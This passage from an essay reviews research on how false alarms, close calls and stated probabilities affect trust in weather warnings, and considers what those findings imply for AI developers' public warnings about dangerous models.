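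Simmons and Sutter did not observe whether anyone sheltered, so they inferred the link between false alarms and behaviour. Places with many false alarms might also differ from other places in ways that a statistical model doesn't account for, such as how well local broadcasters explain a threat.

Trainor, Nagele and colleagues, in *Tornadoes, Social Science, and the False Alarm Effect* (2015), came closer to observing behaviour by asking residents what they had done during severe weather within the past month. The false-alarm ratio in a resident's county predicted whether the resident took protective action, but not how common the resident thought false alarms were.

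The simple version of the fable, in which villagers count the boy's mistakes and lose patience, does not easily explain this, because residents have little opportunity to count false alarms. The US National Weather Service does not tell the public when a warning has proved false or publicise its annual false alarm ratio, which was 74% nationally over five years. People might pick up habits from neighbours or previous storms without forming an accurate idea of the ratio. Something else about the county might also affect both the ratio and the response.

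### Studies that found little effect

Before these results, most research on disasters had found no cry-wolf effect. Trainor and colleagues cite studies of hurricanes, tornadoes and floods in which false alarms did not significantly change how people viewed warnings or what they did. LeClerc cites a 1991 review of hurricane evacuations that found most people who had evacuated unnecessarily would evacuate again. In other field research, however, people who stayed behind often mentioned earlier false alarms as a reason.

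Some of this conflict comes from whether researchers measured people's intentions or their behavior, since a person may sincerely intend to evacuate next time but then stay. People also stay for reasons unrelated to false alarms. When Hurricane Ike approached the Gulf Coast in 2008, about 40% of residents ignored mandatory evacuation orders despite a warning of "certain death". Residents in one hurricane study seemed to object less to false alarms than to official warnings that didn't account for their own situation.

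People may also tolerate a false alarm better when they can see what caused it, as drivers did in an experiment on collision warnings. When a hurricane turns away from the coast, people can see why the forecast was wrong, but when a tornado warning ends in ordinary rain, they can't. An AI developer that withdraws a warning could publish the test result that led it to do so, although no experiment described here has tried this.

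Forecasters can't simply stop giving false alarms, because reducing them can mean missing more events. Between 1986 and 2004 the share of American tornadoes with a warning rose from 25% to 75%, and the average lead time rose from about five minutes to 13. The Christian Science Monitor's *Tornado watchers are missing more storms, giving shorter notice* (2017) describes a later decline in both. Simmons told the newspaper that reducing false alarms had merit. But in the road-salting figures, raising the threshold from 20% to 40% removed 21 false alarms and added nine misses. Another tornado study that Trainor and colleagues cite linked both false alarms and misses to lower trust in the weather service, and lower trust to less willingness to respond in future.

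Field evidence also goes against the finding that changed or conflicting forecasts make people more careful. A study of African Americans in New Orleans found that conflicting evacuation orders before Hurricane Katrina contributed to decisions to stay. Burgeno and Joslyn point out that their own experiments varied the predicted amount of snow, not the advice. People may tolerate changes in a forecast much better than changes in what officials tell them to do.

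The distinction between changing a forecast and changing advice applies to AI companies, which implicitly give advice whenever they restrict or release a model. A company that raises its estimate of a danger is only updating a forecast. But if it calls a class of models too dangerous for general access and then sells a filtered version two months later, it may seem to have reversed its advice, even when the filters justify the release.

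### Close calls

The National Weather Service counts a tornado warning as a false alarm if no tornado touches down in the warned area during the warned period. A warning is therefore counted as a false alarm if the only tornado touches down a mile outside the area, even though residents might be glad to have been warned. Barnes and colleagues argued in *False Alarms and Close Calls* (2007) that classifying warnings only as hits or false alarms hides these close calls, and that people may react to them differently than to warnings followed by no dangerous weather.

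The public has no settled definition either. When Trainor and colleagues asked residents to define a false alarm, the answers varied widely. This could be another reason the official ratio did not predict people's impressions of it. Suppose 74 of 100 warnings are officially false, but residents regard 20 of those as close calls rather than false alarms. The ratio would then be 54% by their count, and residents of two counties with the same official ratio could have very different impressions of how often warnings are false.

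AI has also had close calls. Someone who had feared a serious cyberattack could reasonably see the break-ins during tests in 2026 as evidence that the danger was near, even though no catastrophe followed. There has been no comparable public event in biology, so people who doubt warnings about biological risks have had less reason to reconsider.

Close calls are also easy to abuse. Almost any incident can look like a near-disaster to someone who predicted one, and a forecaster who decides afterwards what was close enough never has to admit a false alarm. Meteorologists could define a close call by distance and time, for example as any tornado within five miles and 30 minutes. There is no such obvious measure of how close a break-in came to a catastrophe.

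### What carries over to AI

The participants in these experiments saw between 24 and 130 outcomes in a single session, while the public record of AI warnings amounts to roughly two independent tests. So nobody can have learned the false-alarm ratio of AI developers from experience, the way a player learns to distrust a recommendation. If residents of tornado country misjudge a ratio based on many warnings, the reputation of AI warnings is even less likely to reflect their accuracy. It probably depends more on a few memorable stories, such as GPT-2's.

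The outcomes of AI warnings are also disputed. Participants in the snow task learned exactly how many inches had fallen, and the large effect of inaccuracy depended on that. When nobody can establish whether a warning was right, the better comparison is with the ratings participants gave before they knew the outcome. At that stage, a changed forecast reduced average trust by 0.14 points in Burgeno and Joslyn's first experiment, 0.19 in the second and 0.32 in the third. These reductions were fairly small, even though no outcome had yet vindicated the revision. But a developer whose warnings remain unsettled also can't gain the trust that accuracy brings.

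The largest difference is that AI companies sell the technology they warn about, whereas weather services have no commercial interest in storms. Participants in the experiments had no reason to suspect their forecasters of an ulterior motive, and Bolton and Katok told theirs that following the recommendations would earn them the most money on average. Burgeno distinguishes trust in a source's competence from trust in its motives and studied only trust in competence. Much of the distrust of AI companies concerns their motives. Giving a probability may not persuade someone who thinks a warning is an advertisement, because a company can exaggerate a probability as easily as a verbal warning.

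Research on company forecasts is closer to this situation. Knowledge at Wharton reports that Stocken, a researcher, thinks managers are as likely to manipulate bad-news forecasts as good-news ones. Stocken disagrees with the common assumption that bad news must be credible because it is against the company's interest, and advises investors to look for the incentives behind any forecast. Managers can overcome some of investors' suspicion by building a reputation for truthful forecasts and helping investors check them. However, earnings forecasts can be checked against results within months, so a manager can build that reputation much faster than an AI developer can.

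Even a well-meaning source can lose trust by shaping its message to get the response it wants. Burgeno gives the example of the World Health Organization, which told the general public in January 2020 that masks offered little protection against the coronavirus and still advised against their general use in April. The advice was partly meant to save masks for health workers, and it stayed the same even as new evidence made it less accurate. The organisation was later criticised on both counts. An AI company would run the same risk if it overstated a danger to win support for regulation or understated it to avoid panic.

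Probabilities may also work less well for dangers that are unlikely but severe. In one of LeClerc's earlier road-salting experiments, the penalty made salting worthwhile when the chance of freezing was between about 17% and 23%. Participants who saw those probabilities salted less often than participants who saw only the temperature forecast, apparently because a one-in-five chance seemed too low to act on. Someone who reads that a model has a 2% chance of contributing to a disaster could react the same way.

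LeClerc considers stating how much a risk has risen instead. By one estimate that LeClerc cites, a smoker's chance of lung cancer is only about 1.25%, which may not sound alarming, but it is almost six times a non-smoker's 0.22%. A developer could similarly say that a risk had doubled since its last model. But relative figures can lead people to take precautions that aren't worthwhile, since a one-in-a-million risk is still tiny after it doubles. Giving both figures would show readers how large the risk is and how much it has grown.

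The benefit of adding a probability to a recommendation is the finding most likely to carry over to AI warnings. Different researchers found it under different rules, in tasks about ice and in an abstract game, and Burgeno found a similar benefit from adding probabilities to snow forecasts. Several experiments have also found that accuracy matters more than consistency, but they all come from one research group and use nearly the same task. Almost everyone in these studies was an American university student making small decisions for small rewards. The main audience for AI warnings includes governments and security teams, who may be better at using probabilities but also have to justify expensive decisions to other people.

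Burgeno and Joslyn call for tests in other fields, over longer periods and with different consequences. The road-salting design would suit AI warnings quite well. Researchers could show people a history of warnings with known outcomes, vary the false-alarm ratio and whether the warnings include probabilities, and ask how much they would pay to guard against the next danger. They could also tell half the participants that the warnings came from the company selling the model, and the other half that they came from an independent laboratory. If participants trusted the company less than the laboratory despite the identical record, the difference would measure distrust of the company's motives separately from distrust of its competence.
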